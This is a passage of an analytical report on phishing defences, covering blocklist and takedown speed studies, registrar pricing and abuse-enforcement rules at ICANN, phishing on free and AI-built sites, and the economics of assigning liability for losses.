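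The tests exposed a serious gap in protection on phones. The researchers set up some pages to open only on mobile devices. Google blocklisted all of them for desktop browsers, where nobody could have opened them, but mobile Chrome and mobile Safari gave no warning. Google may have fixed this since 2019. If not, an attacker who sends parcel notices by text could exploit the gap.

Including evidence in reports helped get fake pages hidden from crawlers onto Google's blocklist. When the researchers reported only the pages' addresses, Google added 20% of them to its blocklist. When they used a Chrome extension that also sends evidence, Google added 91%, although that took about ten hours. Someone who has seen a fake page can prove that it exists even if the crawler gets an error message.

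Blocklists also depend on the work of other companies. In the September 2019 round, Google's coverage of the simplest pages fell from 100% to 65%. The researchers traced much of the drop to PayPal, whose crawler had apparently stopped visiting most of the pages they reported to it. PayPal fixed the problem after the researchers pointed it out.

### How soon the victims come

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, found a way to count victims as they arrived at fake pages. Many of these pages load a logo or other files directly from the real company's website, and some send the victim there afterwards, so the real company's servers record the visit. The researchers examined a year of these records, from October 2018 to September 2019, at a large financial company. They found 4.8 million visits by people the company recognised, and the company could tell which of these people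 later suffered fraud.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Attackers seem to have tested their pages about an hour before the first victim arrived. The page did not appear in either APWG's or the company's own collection of phishing reports until almost nine hours after that first victim arrived. By then, 63% of the victims had visited. "Victims" here means customers whose accounts someone later broke into or stole from, so the attack had very probably fooled them.

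A perfect blocklist that reacted the moment a page was reported could therefore have protected only the other 37%. Real browsers took longer, and attacks were still 72% as effective an hour after detection as just before it. That fell to 44% after two hours and to less than 10% from the seventh hour on. So warnings work well once they appear, and the main weakness is the time before anybody reports the page.

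Individual attacks differ widely from the averages. The biggest tenth of attacks drew 89% of the victims, and some of these attacks stayed online for up to nine months on a single hacked domain. Even a slow takedown of attacks like these would have protected many people.

These data come from one company's customers about seven years ago, and the method covered only about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated the company. A page that copies nothing from the real website doesn't appear in that website's records. This could make AI-written pages harder to count, since models often redraw a logo where a phishing kit would reuse the original.

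The company still had some time to act after a victim's mistake. In the same records, an average of 5.2 days passed between a visit to the fake page and a fraudulent transaction, though the fastest thieves needed less than an hour. A bank that recognises its own customers in such records can lock their accounts before thieves take the money, and this company secured the accounts of affected customers. The real Northline, as a courier, could not do this because it has no control over its customers' cards.

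### Why some studies count hours and others days

Two more recent studies cover phishing against many brands instead of one. Both draw mainly on APWG's reports, but their findings seem to conflict on whether phishing lasts for hours or weeks.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, collected 286,237 phishing addresses over five months and had a crawler open each one every 30 minutes. They counted a page as gone when three visits in a row failed. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, collected 690,502 phishing domain names, rather than page addresses, over the 39 months ending in October 2024. For those with usable records, they noted when the name was registered, when it first appeared on a blocklist, and when it disappeared from the zone file, the registry's list of working names.

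The two studies and *Sunrise to Sunset* measure different stretches of an attack:

| Study | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sunrise to Sunset* | the first victim visits | someone reports the page | not given | 8.7 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | APWG lists the page | the page stops responding | 5.46 hours | 54 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | APWG lists the page | Google lists the page | 5.8 hours | 109 hours |
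| Lim and colleagues | a criminal registers the domain | a blocklist includes it | 16.3 days | 206 days |
| Lim and colleagues | a blocklist includes the domain | the name leaves the zone file | not given | 11.5 days |

A single attack could fit all the shorter figures. Suppose the Northline attacker buys the domain on 1 March but sends no notices until 9 a.m. on 17 March. The first victim visits a few minutes later. APWG lists the page at 6 p.m., and it stops responding before midnight. The domain stays in the zone file until 28 March. Detection would then take 16 days from the purchase, but victims would be at risk for less than 15 hours, and the page would be unlisted for nearly nine of them.

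The 16.3 days are therefore a poor measure of danger to the public, because a domain name harms no one until it is used, and some criminals leave names idle on purpose. The figure is a better measure of how long a registrar has to examine a suspicious purchase before a blocklist could help it.

For hacked sites, the time since registration means even less, because the owner usually registered the domain long before anyone attacked it. Lim and colleagues report a median of 86 days for domains they class as hacked, which is surprisingly short for established businesses. Like Strutt and Piscitello, they counted a domain as hacked if it did not meet their criteria for malicious registration, so criminals probably registered many of these too.

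It also matters whether a study reports the median or the mean. Half the pages that Lee and colleagues followed were gone within five and a half hours of listing, but a few lasted for weeks, which pulled the mean up to 54 hours. Similarly, half of Google's listings came within six hours, but the mean delay was 4.5 days. Lee and colleagues emphasise the mean and say that 84% of phishing sites were gone before Google detected them, a figure that appears to come from comparing each site's lifetime with the 4.5-day mean. But the sites Google listed had a median life of nearly eight hours, so many of the warnings probably arrived while the page was still up.

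*Sunrise to Sunset* found that the period before APWG lists a page lasted nearly nine hours and included most of the victims' visits. Lee and colleagues call this period minimal and cite that study in support. Their figure of 5.46 hours is best read as the time a page survives after most of its victims may already have come.

Delivery scams start and end quickly. Pages that imitated the US Postal Service stayed up for a median of 1.76 hours after listing, compared with 8.68 hours for pages that imitated Facebook. Lim and colleagues found a median of 1.4 days between registration and detection for domains that imitated the Postal Service, compared with 440 days for those that imitated Microsoft. Attackers who send parcel notices seem to buy a domain, use it at once and expect to lose it.

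### Removed, abandoned or hidden

A phishing page may stop responding for reasons other than action by a registrar or host. Lee and colleagues examined the errors their crawler received from about 90,000 phishing domains. In 67% of cases the domain name no longer led to any server, in 27% the server returned a "page not found" error, and most of the rest timed out.

These errors don't show who took a site down. A domain name stops working whether the registrar suspends it or the attacker deletes its DNS records. A page may disappear because the host removed it, or because the attacker had collected enough card numbers and removed it to leave no evidence. Either could explain why delivery pages are short-lived. Lee and colleagues suggest that these attackers plan for quick, aggressive campaigns.

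The page may also still be online, because a site that recognises the researchers' crawler can send it errors while still showing victims the form. Lee and colleagues used software to make their crawler look like an ordinary visitor, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it. Another 3.2% of the addresses came back online after the three failed visits.

Changing a page's appearance may help it survive, as the researchers conclude, but a similar problem keeps their comparison from showing this. Pages that changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with under two hours for pages that changed once. But a crawler that visits every half hour can record only about four versions of a page that lasts two hours, so only a long-lived page could reach 100 changes.

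Lim and colleagues describe the domains as remaining accessible for 11.5 days, but victims may have been safe much earlier, because a name can stay in the zone file long after the host has deleted the fake page. The delay still matters, since whoever controls a working name can point it at a new page. Names that closely resembled a brand's lasted longest, 23 days on average, even though they should be among the easiest to recognise.

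Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026, *ReDence*) reported 4,042 scam sites to 71 companies that hosted them or had registered their domains. A week later, 41% of the sites were unreachable. Twenty-six companies confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, about a third of those that had disappeared. Another 27 never replied, and 18 only acknowledged the message. Some of these 45 companies may have removed sites without saying so, but the cause of most disappearances remains unknown.

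### What a low listing rate means for users

Google blocklisted 18.4% of the addresses in *7 Days Later*, but 92.9% of the simple test pages in *PhishTime*. Most of that gap probably comes from how Google learned about the pages. *PhishTime* reported every page to Google, while Lee and colleagues believe that Google had no access to APWG's reports and had to find the pages itself. The real pages were also more likely to hide from crawlers than the simplest test pages were. If this explanation is right, sharing reports between organisations would help more than building a better classifier.

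Browsers may have protected more than 18.4% of potential victims. Lee and colleagues compared addresses with a copy of Google's list and did not test what a browser would show, so they missed any warnings from the classifiers inside Chrome. A mail filter may also have stopped the message before anyone could click. The pages that Google never listed had a median life of 2.67 hours, so some vanished too quickly for a listing to matter much.

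A count of addresses also gives a page with no visitors the same weight as one with thousands. If Google listed the few attacks that draw most of the victims, 18% of addresses could cover far more than 18% of the people at risk. Lee and colleagues think Google prioritizes high-impact sites, but they infer this from how long the sites lasted and how elaborate they were, without knowing how many people visited. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, the attacks with the most victims were also good at avoiding warnings, which is a reason to doubt that Google does this.

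Redirects complicate the count further, because an attacker can send out dozens of different links that all lead to one fake page. Google would only need to list the final page, since a warning there would stop everybody. But Lee and colleagues examined 1,994 groups of such links and found that Google had listed at least one address in only 189 groups and the final page in only 29.

A listing rate can also make protection look better than it is, because a page that Google lists on the third day counts as covered even if the last victim came on the first. The rate also rises with the number of lists checked. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and finds others in the same campaign. The system found 77,391 new addresses, and 80.5% of them were later flagged by at least one of 90 security products. No browser checks all 90, so that percentage is a poor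 measure of what an ordinary user would have seen.

### Scams that never ask for a password

Kaur and colleagues avoided several of these problems by opening each site in real browsers. They also looked for scams in general, including fake shops, investment platforms and job offers.

The researchers began with the public logs that record new security certificates, which most websites need. From 1 to 28 October 2026, they processed 21.7 million domains, of which 552,809 led to a working website. Their system, ReDence, uses language models to click through a site's pages, fill in forms with invented details and search the web for the company that supposedly runs the site. It flagged 4,054 sites, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 4,042 of them were scams.

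As soon as ReDence identified a site, Kaur and colleagues tested it against four protections: Google's in Chrome, Microsoft's in Edge, and browser extensions from Malwarebytes and Norton. Each initially warned about 15% to 20% of the sites, and all four together caught 27.5%. The researchers immediately reported every site. Over the next seven days, Google's coverage rose from 16.3% to 33.0%, and Norton's, the highest, from 20.1% to 46.1%. The protection companies confirmed that the reports had helped them identify 412 sites. The researchers do not attribute the whole increase to their reports, because the companies were also finding sites on their own.

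The protections did much better against credential phishing. At least one of the four caught 61.2% of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details or similar credentials, but only 17.4% of the other 3,108. Most people have only their browser's own protection, and for them the gap was wider still:

| Action at the first check | Credential phishing | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Google warned | 44.1% | 7.9% |
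| Microsoft warned | 41.6% | 7.3% |
| At least one of four protections warned | 61.2% | 17.4% |
| Site already unreachable | 34.8% | 12.6% |

Google's figures may flatter it slightly, since the researchers turned on Chrome's "Enhanced protection", which makes extra checks that the default setting does not.

Warnings about other scams also took longer to arrive. The median delay before Chrome's warning was about 30 hours for sites posing as banks or card companies and 96 hours for fake shops. These medians seem to leave out sites that already had a warning at the first check. After a week, Chrome showed warnings for 70% of the fake banks but only 27% of the fake shops.

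A fake bank page is easier to recognise than a fake shop because software can compare it with the real login page and flag the wrong address. A fake shop may copy nobody, and its first page may look like an ordinary small business site. Kaur and colleagues describe a site that offered a free backpack in the name of a sporting goods chain. Visitors had to answer four questions and play a game with gift boxes before the site asked for a delivery address and card details, so a crawler that opened only the first page would never have reached the card form. ReDence completed the steps and also detected that the countdown clock restarted whenever it ran out.

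People find these sites hard to judge too. In a separate test, two trained reviewers had up to two minutes to examine each of 60 scam sites. They correctly identified 37, were unsure about 13 and took 10 for honest businesses. They also wrongly flagged four of 60 honest sites. If list operators were stricter with unfamiliar shops, they would probably block more honest ones.

The Northline page falls between these groups. It imitates a known brand, which should make it easier to detect, but it asks for a small payment rather than a password. The high detection rate for credential phishing is therefore an optimistic estimate for this page, and it would be badly misleading for the romance scams and fake investments for which criminals have used ChatGPT.

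ReDence starts from newly certified domains, so its results are less informative about fake pages on hacked websites or free subdomains. The researchers checked 2,000 of the nearly 549,000 sites it had passed as harmless and found one scam. At that rate, it would have missed a few hundred scams among those sites.

### Takedowns in minutes

Companies that sell takedown services report much faster results. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives a median takedown time of 33 minutes for phishing, compared with an industry average of about 24 hours. Netcraft attributes its speed to automated evidence, direct connections to hosts and registrars, and software that follows up when a request stalls.

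This may well be true, but the comparison is weak because it sets Netcraft's median against an average for everybody else. In Lee and colleagues' data, the mean was ten times the median for the same pages, so a difference of that size can appear even when the speeds are the same. Netcraft also does not say when it starts counting. If it starts when it confirms a page or sends its request, the 33 minutes leave out the time it took to find the page. In *Sunrise to Sunset* that time was nearly nine hours, and a takedown 33 minutes later would have come after most of the victims had arrived. Netcraft concedes that a fast service leaves the same gap if it finds only a fraction of the threats.

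*INFERMAL* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed up for about an hour on average, whether or not the researchers had reported them, so quick removal is not unique to paid services either.

Continuous, independent measurement would make such claims easier to check. *PhishTime* describes a plan to turn its tests into a permanent service with APWG, and APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* describes a project to measure how quickly and how well blocklists update. Such monitoring would reveal a failure like PayPal's within days. To count victims, researchers would still need records from the companies that phishers imitate.

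Besides its claims about speed, Netcraft says that attacks on its customers fell by 44% over five years while attacks elsewhere kept rising, because attackers turn to easier targets when they keep losing their sites. That is a good reason for a bank to buy the service, but if the attackers are now robbing another bank's customers, the takedowns have moved some of the theft without preventing it.

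## Whether stricter registration and hosting reduce phishing or move it

Registrars can obstruct phishers before a phishing page exists by raising prices, asking for proof of identity or refusing to sell hundreds of names at once to a new customer. But the Northline attacker can try another registrar, open a free site or break into the bakery's. A stricter rule reduces phishing only if some of the people it turns away give up or attack less often. A study of only the registrar with the rule can't show whether they do.

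### What phishers look for in a registrar

*INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study, examined why phishing domains cluster at certain registrars and under certain domain endings. The researchers began with 534,000 web addresses, from 108,000 domains, that three phishing blocklists published between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked sites, they kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when blocklisted and that a registrar or registry suspended within the following month. Of the 28,000 that remained, they had price records for 14,474, sold by 31 registrars. They compared these with about 15,400 apparently legitimate domains from the same period.

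The researchers then recorded 73 features of the registrars and domain endings. These included price, discounts, payment methods, free extras, checks before the sale and how quickly the registrar suspended bad domains. To test the checks, the researchers opened accounts with faulty contact details and tried to buy suspicious names. Only six of the 31 registrars confirmed that a phone number worked. Only two stopped the researchers from adding names like "facebook-login-page" to the shopping cart. Another registrar automatically suggested that name for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users".

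The researchers combined the features into 14 variables and fitted two statistical models. The first estimates how many phishing domains to expect for each of 1,066 combinations of a registrar and a domain ending. A change in any variable multiplies the expected number. The coefficient for discounts is 0.40, so each extra dollar of discount multiplies the expected number by e^0.40, or about 1.49, if the other variables stay the same. The second model estimates the odds that an individual domain is malicious rather than legitimate, allowing for other differences between registrars and endings.

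| What the registrar or ending offers or requires | Number of phishing domains (first model) | Odds that a domain is malicious (second model) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 more discount | 49% higher | 1.3% higher |
| $1 lower price | 6.6% higher | no clear difference |
| Free web hosting | 88% higher | no clear difference |
| Software can buy names or open accounts (API) | 401% higher | no clear difference |
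| Email or phone check before the sale | 70% lower | no clear difference |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% lower | 19% lower |

The 49% figure applies only to advertised discounts, although the study's abstract attributes it to each dollar off the registration fee and Rose and Aaron repeat this. A price that is a dollar lower without an advertised discount is associated with an increase of only 6.6%. A phisher who never renews should value both savings equally, so advertised discounts are probably also a sign of something else, such as a registrar trying hard to sell in volume.

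The two models also differ widely on discounts. If the first held for large discounts, a $10 discount would go with more than 50 times as many phishing domains. In the second, the same discount raises the odds that a domain is malicious by about 14%. This is most likely because the first model counts phishing domains without adjusting for how many domains a registrar sells. A big registrar that offers discounts and automated ordering will sell more names to everyone, including phishers. The second model tests whether phishers respond to an offer more than honest customers do, and for most features there was no clear evidence of this. It covers only 38 registrars, though, so it could easily miss a real difference.

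### Why the estimates don't measure prevention

ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the percentages are correlations and don't show that any one feature causes abuse. For example, registrars that include a free security certificate had 81% fewer phishing domains in the study's first model, although phishers would presumably want one. Only 235 of the phishing domains came with a free certificate, and only 254 with free web hosting, so other practices at a few registrars could explain the results for both offers.

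The researchers also knew which features each registrar offered but not which ones buyers used. A phisher may have bought a domain by hand from a registrar that offered an API. The sample excluded Gname and NiceNIC, two of the four registrars with the most phishing domains, because their price records were missing. The study also included only domains suspended within a month, which left out those at registrars that ignore complaints. This exclusion weakens its finding that slow suspension does not attract phishers.

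The evidence is strongest for restrictions on who may register a domain, because they matter in both models. ICANN describes them as identity checks and registration delays, but the variable combines 14 restrictions, including requirements that buyers live in a particular region or belong to a particular profession. Few fraudsters would bother to qualify for a domain ending reserved for lawyers, but that is little evidence of what would happen if registering a .com domain required a passport.

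Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, a summary by the study's lead author, says that such measures do not seem to deter honest buyers. The second model supports a weaker claim. Restrictions are associated with a lower share of malicious domains, so they seem to deter phishers more than honest buyers, but they could still deter many of both. *INFERMAL* acknowledges that a stricter process may put off customers who want to buy quickly.

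Even if these estimates were exact, they would not show whether phishing fell or moved, because the study compares registrars with one another. If every phisher avoided the strict registrars and bought just as many names from the lax ones, strict registrars would have far fewer phishing domains, as the study found, but the total would stay the same. The study also excluded free subdomains and hacked sites, which phishers could easily turn to when domains become harder to buy. The researchers expect that if every registrar adopted strict checks, some criminals would use stolen identities or break into legitimate websites.

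### What happened when prices and rules changed

A change at one registry gives better evidence of cause, especially if someone tracks the criminals afterwards. *INFERMAL* describes such a case from a 2011 paper by Liu and colleagues. The registry for China's .cn raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and began requiring documents from buyers. The number of spam domains under .cn fell significantly, and the spammers switched to other domain endings. Because the price and the paperwork changed together, it is unclear which mattered more, but the case shows that a strict policy can reduce spam under one ending without stopping the spammers.

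The benefit to .cn does not seem to have lasted either. ICANN reports that .cn still requires identity verification but is among the most abused domain endings, while Denmark's .dk also checks identities and reports little abuse. Checks that accept stolen documents mainly inconvenience honest customers, and ICANN thinks the difference between .cn and .dk lies in how well each registry carries out its checks and in the wider circumstances.

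Freenom, at the other extreme, gave away names under five national endings, including .tk and .ml. *INFERMAL* reports that it once accounted for 28% of all malicious registrations. An earlier study found 331 times as many phishing domains under free endings as under paid ones. Freenom no longer manages those endings, but its former users could replace their free domains cheaply, since nearly half the phishing domains in *INFERMAL*'s sample cost $2 or less.

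A higher price would hurt attackers more if they need many domain names. If the price rose from $2 to $10, the Northline attacker would pay another $8, which a single stolen card would more than cover. FUNNULL, the sanctioned supplier to scammers, seems to have bought at least 100,000 names under .loan, so the same rise would have cost it about $800,000. That is a serious expense, but American victims of the scams FUNNULL served have reported losing more than $200 million. To stop those scams, the price might have to be high enough to trouble many honest buyers too.

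FUNNULL also shows how hard it is to shut out a determined customer. The sanctions made it illegal for American companies to deal with FUNNULL, but Rose and Aaron found that it then registered thousands more .loan names, including large sets through American registrars. Most of its existing .loan names also kept working. A registrar that does not recognise a sanctioned customer is unlikely to recognise an ordinary phisher whom a competitor has turned away.

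Rose and Aaron traced malicious registrations from 2025 to 2,684 registrars, or 88% of those that ICANN accredits. They note that abuse often moves between registrars and domain endings, in bursts that last less than four months. However, five registrars sold half of the blocklisted names. Stricter rules at those five would hinder criminals if the five are unusually convenient for them, but criminals would probably move elsewhere if the five are only temporarily popular.

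A domain ending can be cheap without attracting heavy abuse. The .xyz ending grew from 4.4 million to 8.7 million names in 2025, and only 3.8% of its new names appeared on blocklists. Rose and Aaron could not tell how its registry kept abuse low. By contrast, a Japanese registrar sold .bond names for about 75 cents each and registered more than a million of them in the last two months of the year. Somebody registered one batch of 10,848 names in just over five hours, and all of them later appeared on blocklists.

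### The duty to act on abuse

Since ICANN began enforcing new contract terms on 5 April 2024, registrars and registries for generic domain endings, such as .com, have had to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing or another form of DNS abuse. Before that, registrars had to deal with complaints, but their contracts did not clearly specify how or how fast.

ICANN can end the accreditation of a registrar that does not comply. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) describes how ICANN did this to Trustname on 27 August 2026, after trying for months to get the company to act on phishing reports. NetBeacon calls Trustname a "bulletproof" registrar, meaning one that criminals can count on to ignore complaints. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that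 ICANN terminated another registrar, IPIP, around the same time, but for reasons such as unpaid fees and missing registration data.

A registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer sell generic domains, which is a much stronger penalty than having a few names suspended. The penalty may also frighten other registrars that ignore reports. But the process took months in Trustname's case, and its customers could look for another registrar in the meantime.

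According to CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement*, ICANN also publishes a dashboard of complaints, which now covers August 2025 to July 2026 and separates allegations from complaints that ICANN's staff consider actionable, and domains that criminals bought from those they hacked. CADE points out that the data cannot show whether enforcement has become more effective, since a rise in cases may only mean that more people are complaining.

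The .top ending, one of the cheapest and most abused, shows little sign of improvement. In *INFERMAL*'s sample, which predates the duty, about 14% of phishing domains ended in .top. In 2025, the first full year under the duty, .top accounted for 22% of the new malicious names that Rose and Aaron found on blocklists. More than a third of the 5.2 million .top names created that year were among them. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because *INFERMAL* counted only phishing and Rose and Aaron counted every kind of abuse. Still, if the duty had made .top unattractive to criminals, the later figure should show some effect. A Hong Kong company, Zhongze International, took over .top in January 2026, so the 2026 figures will also reflect new management.

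Suspensions were rare in the small domain endings that Rose and Aaron examined closely. By September 2025, registrars and registries had removed 16% of the blocklisted names under .pink and 9% of those under .gift. They may not have broken their contracts, because ICANN's definition of abuse does not cover scams without phishing or malware. Many of the names belonged to FUNNULL, which served investment scams as well as phishing.

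The duty can achieve only so much because it applies after a criminal has bought the name, and usually after somebody has reported it. By then, most victims may have visited the page. If *INFERMAL* is right that phishers care little about how quickly a registrar suspends names, the duty won't deter them from buying names, but it can still protect people who would have visited a page later.

### One new name in ten

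Rose and Aaron's main finding suggests that criminals still buy many domains. Of the 84,961,989 generic domains created in 2025, blocklists had added 8,496,811, or 10%, by 18 May 2026. In January 2025 alone, buyers registered 723,000 names that later appeared on a blocklist, while the total number of generic domains grew by only 408,000.

Rose and Aaron combined eight blocklists, added domains from some known criminal campaigns, counted each domain once and matched the list with registration records. Using much the same tests as the Cybercrime Information Center, they judged that criminals had bought about 98% of these domains and hacked the rest.

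They also estimate that the true share may be about 20%. They expect blocklists to add more of 2025's names during 2026, which would bring the share to 12%, or about 10.1 million. They then add two names for every three listed, based on an earlier ICANN study of batches, which gives 16.8 million. This estimate is much less certain than the 10% because it assumes that a ratio from the first quarter of 2025 holds for the whole year. It may also count some names twice, since a name from a known batch can appear on a blocklist later.

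The Internet infrastructure industry objects even to the lower figure. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, Christian Dawson, who runs the trade association i2Coalition, argues that a blocklist entry may justify filtering an email but is poor evidence for suspending a domain. He also complains that the count includes scams and unclassified listings that fall outside ICANN's definition of abuse, and that two of the eight lists supply most of the names. A contributor to an ICANN mailing list who signs as karl (2026) compares blocklist entries to hearsay but accepts that they could help identify registrations worth a closer look.

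In *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, Aaron replies that the report never called for registrars to suspend every listed name. Its tables focus on names that criminals bought, and suspending those should not hurt anyone else. Aaron also thinks it makes little sense to ignore investment scams just because ICANN's definition excludes them, given how much money people lose to them.

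Both sides have a point. The 10% is good evidence of how many new names security companies consider dangerous, but it doesn't count phishing domains or names that registrars had a duty to suspend. A later study by ICANN's own researchers looked only at phishing, malware and the control of infected computers. It found about 4,000 recently registered names a day on blocklists during one week of September 2025, according to OSIR's *ICANN* (2026). At that rate, the yearly total would be about 1.5 million, or less than 2% of new names. One week is a small sample, but the difference from 10% is large enough to matter.

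Dawson is less convincing when he says that differences between counts reflect different aims and not missed abuse. For November 2025, Rose and Aaron found 299,369 phishing domains, while NetBeacon, which uses fewer lists, found 28,076. Both were counting phishing, so most of that gap must come from how many sources they used and how they classified the entries. Any test of whether a new rule has reduced phishing should therefore use the same lists throughout, because switching lists could raise the count even if phishing had not increased.

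### Checking a customer's other domains

Under the current contracts, a registrar that confirms one phishing domain does not have to check the customer's other domains. In August 2026, a working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that develops policy for generic domains, proposed changing this.

GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) would require a registrar to check for associated domains whenever it has actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain for DNS abuse. The evidence could come from an outside report or the registrar's own monitoring, and the abuse could already have ended. So a phisher who shut down the Northline page before the registrar looked could still trigger a check. A hacked domain like the bakery's would not, because the hack gives no reason to suspect the owner's other domains.

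The registrar would then look for connections, such as shared accounts or servers, or similar names. It would have to consider information it can reasonably obtain in its normal work, but it would not have to collect new data or review every name it manages. A check may cover a few domains or a whole campaign, depending on the evidence. If a reseller sold the names, the registrar could ask the reseller to investigate but would remain responsible for the result.

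Finding a connection would not by itself justify a suspension. Under the draft, registrars should not assume that one person controls all the domains that share a reseller or a privacy service, which replaces many customers' contact details with its own. They should also use no more personal data than the check requires.

ICANN's researchers have since estimated how often such checks might find an associated domain. OSIR reports that 56.4% of the malicious names in the September sample had at least one. Using only public data, the researchers looked for names registered through the same registrar, with the same name servers, within seconds or hours of a known malicious one. They also looked for names that started working on the same server at about the same time, and then used a classifier to check whether the names resembled each other.

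For the remaining 44%, the public data showed no connection. A registrar might find connections that the public data doesn't show, because it can see accounts and payments. But it would find little if an attacker used a separate account to buy each name.

OSIR, which has an interest because it sells automated domain registration, shares EuroDNS's worry that honest businesses that register names automatically would show the same signals. Their worry is a good reason to have someone look at the sites before suspending the names, as the draft would allow, but it doesn't justify skipping the check.

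The larger weakness is that the draft covers only the registrar's own customers. Registrars would not have to share what they find with each other, so FUNNULL could still protect part of a numbered series of domains by splitting it among several registrars, as it has done before. Some companies also hold many accreditations (Gname's group has 501), and the rule would work much better if a check under one accreditation covered the others.

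Even so, checks of this kind should raise a bulk buyer's costs more than single suspensions do. If a registrar finds and suspends a whole batch of 100 names that cost $2 each, the attacker loses $200 and has to set up a new campaign. Some attackers will do that, perhaps with smaller batches and more accounts, but those precautions also take time and money.

The proposal is not yet in force. According to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, commenters broadly supported it but asked for safeguards so that a weak connection does not lead to action against a legitimate domain. The working group has to consider the comments and write a final report, which then needs the approval of the GNSO's council and ICANN's board.

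Limits on automated buying are further off. The council approved work on them in December 2025 but put off starting the group that will do it. GoDaddy has already restricted parts of its API to customers who own a minimum number of domains or belong to its discount club. *INFERMAL*'s data predate that change, so comparing phishing domains registered through GoDaddy before and after it would be a better test than the 401% estimate.

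### Free sites and AI website builders

A phisher who finds domains too expensive or troublesome to register can use a free site on a provider's own domain. *INFERMAL* gives an example from July 2024, a fake AT&T page whose address began with "attsecure0" and ended with the name of Weebly, a website builder. The attacker did not need a registrar, so higher domain prices and checks on associated domains would have made no difference.

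Strutt and Piscitello have tracked phishing on free and cheap hosting for six years. The number of attacks fell between their 2024 and 2025 studies, largely because phishing on Google's Blogspot declined, then rose again in the 2026 study as attackers used other providers much more. The five most abused providers also changed considerably over the six years.

This looks like displacement from one provider to another, but the totals cannot prove it. Some phishers who left Blogspot may have stopped phishing, and different people may have started elsewhere. Researchers would have to track the same phishers over time to find out, perhaps through reused code or the accounts that receive the stolen passwords.

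Attackers move away from free hosting as well as towards it. In the Cybercrime Information Center's latest quarterly figures, phishing attacks using subdomain providers had fallen, while criminals had bought a larger share of phishing domains themselves. Domain names are on sale for a dollar or two, so a free site saves little money. Its main attractions are the provider's trusted name and a quick start. If ICANN's rules made domains harder to buy, those attractions would matter more, and subdomain providers would have to deal with the additional phishing.

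Some of these providers now also offer to build the page. Strutt and Piscitello report that v0, Vercel's AI builder, can produce near-identical copies of a brand's page with working login forms. The phisher no longer needs a separate model, kit or server. But a company that controls the host may still not notice what is on it, as these providers' trouble with disguised scripts shows.

A company in this position should still find phishing easier to recognise than a model's operator or a host would alone. Suppose the Northline attacker asks a builder for a courier's payment page and publishes it on the same service. Seen separately, the request could have come from the courier's web designer and the page could be an unfinished design. But the company can see that a new account with no connection to Northline asked for a copy of its page, added a form that collects card numbers and is now publishing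 it for anyone to visit. The company could hold the page for review before any victim sees it, and an honest designer would lose only a little time.

That would avoid much of the trouble with refusals, because the company could check only what people publish and let them design freely. It would also give the company a reason to examine the account's other pages, as the GNSO proposal would require of registrars.

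The advantage disappears if the phisher splits the work between companies. A phisher can make a page with v0 and put it on another company's server, where the host never sees the request to v0. A phisher can also upload a phishing kit to Vercel without using v0. So a builder that checks only its own AI's output would miss kits, and a rule aimed only at AI-made pages would give phishers a reason to use kits instead. Checking every page at publication would cover both kits and AI-made pages.

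## Whom the law can hold responsible

A website builder that checks every page before publication pays for the checks, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise lose money. Liability can give the company a reason to look for fake pages, because it would have to compensate their victims. Suing the thief is often impractical, since victims rarely learn the thief's name and a judgment is worth little against someone abroad with no assets to seize, so victims and lawmakers turn to the companies whose services the thief used.

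### The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that it takes two parties to produce a harm, so knowing its cause does not settle who should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the law put the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, a party lawyers now call the least-cost avoider.

Suppose the Northline campaign would steal $10,000. The registrar could prevent it by spending $50 on checks, and the victims' mail provider could prevent it by spending $400. If the registrar has to pay for the theft, it will spend the $50. If the mail provider has to pay instead, it will spend $400, which is $350 more than necessary. If neither has to pay, the victims lose $10,000, because they don't find out that they are victims in time to pay the registrar to run the checks.

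These costs have to include the harm to honest people. If the registrar's checks also cost honest businesses $600 in delays and rejections, the mail provider becomes the least-cost avoider. A rule that makes the registrar pay for missed fraud but not for this harm would lead it to turn away too many customers.

The theory works best when either company could prevent the harm alone, but stopping phishing often takes both. A mail provider may be the first to find the fake page, but only the host can delete it. If each step costs $100 and is useless without the other, the cheapest solution costs $200 and requires both companies, so neither is the least-cost avoider. Putting the whole loss on the host works only if it can get the mail provider's reports, perhaps by paying for them. Splitting the loss gives each company a reason to spend $100 to avoid losing $5,000, but only if it expects the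 other to act too.

A negligence rule avoids some of this difficulty, because a company that took reasonable care pays nothing, whatever the other company did. Landes and Posner found in 1980 that several kinds of liability rule promote efficiency when two parties together injure a third, according to Golding's *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*. But to apply a negligence rule, a court has to know what reasonable care is. For a registrar such as Namecheap, which confirmed only about a quarter of the phishing reports it received in 2025, a judge would have to decide how quickly its staff should have read the report about the site that caused the harm.

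Someone also has to bear the loss when an attack succeeds even though every company was careful. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) describes how legal systems have traditionally put this loss entirely on the injurer or entirely on the victim, and examines when sharing it might be better. Who bears the loss affects how much people engage in an activity as well as how careful they are. A host that had to pay for every theft might stop offering free sites, and customers who always got their money back might take more risks.

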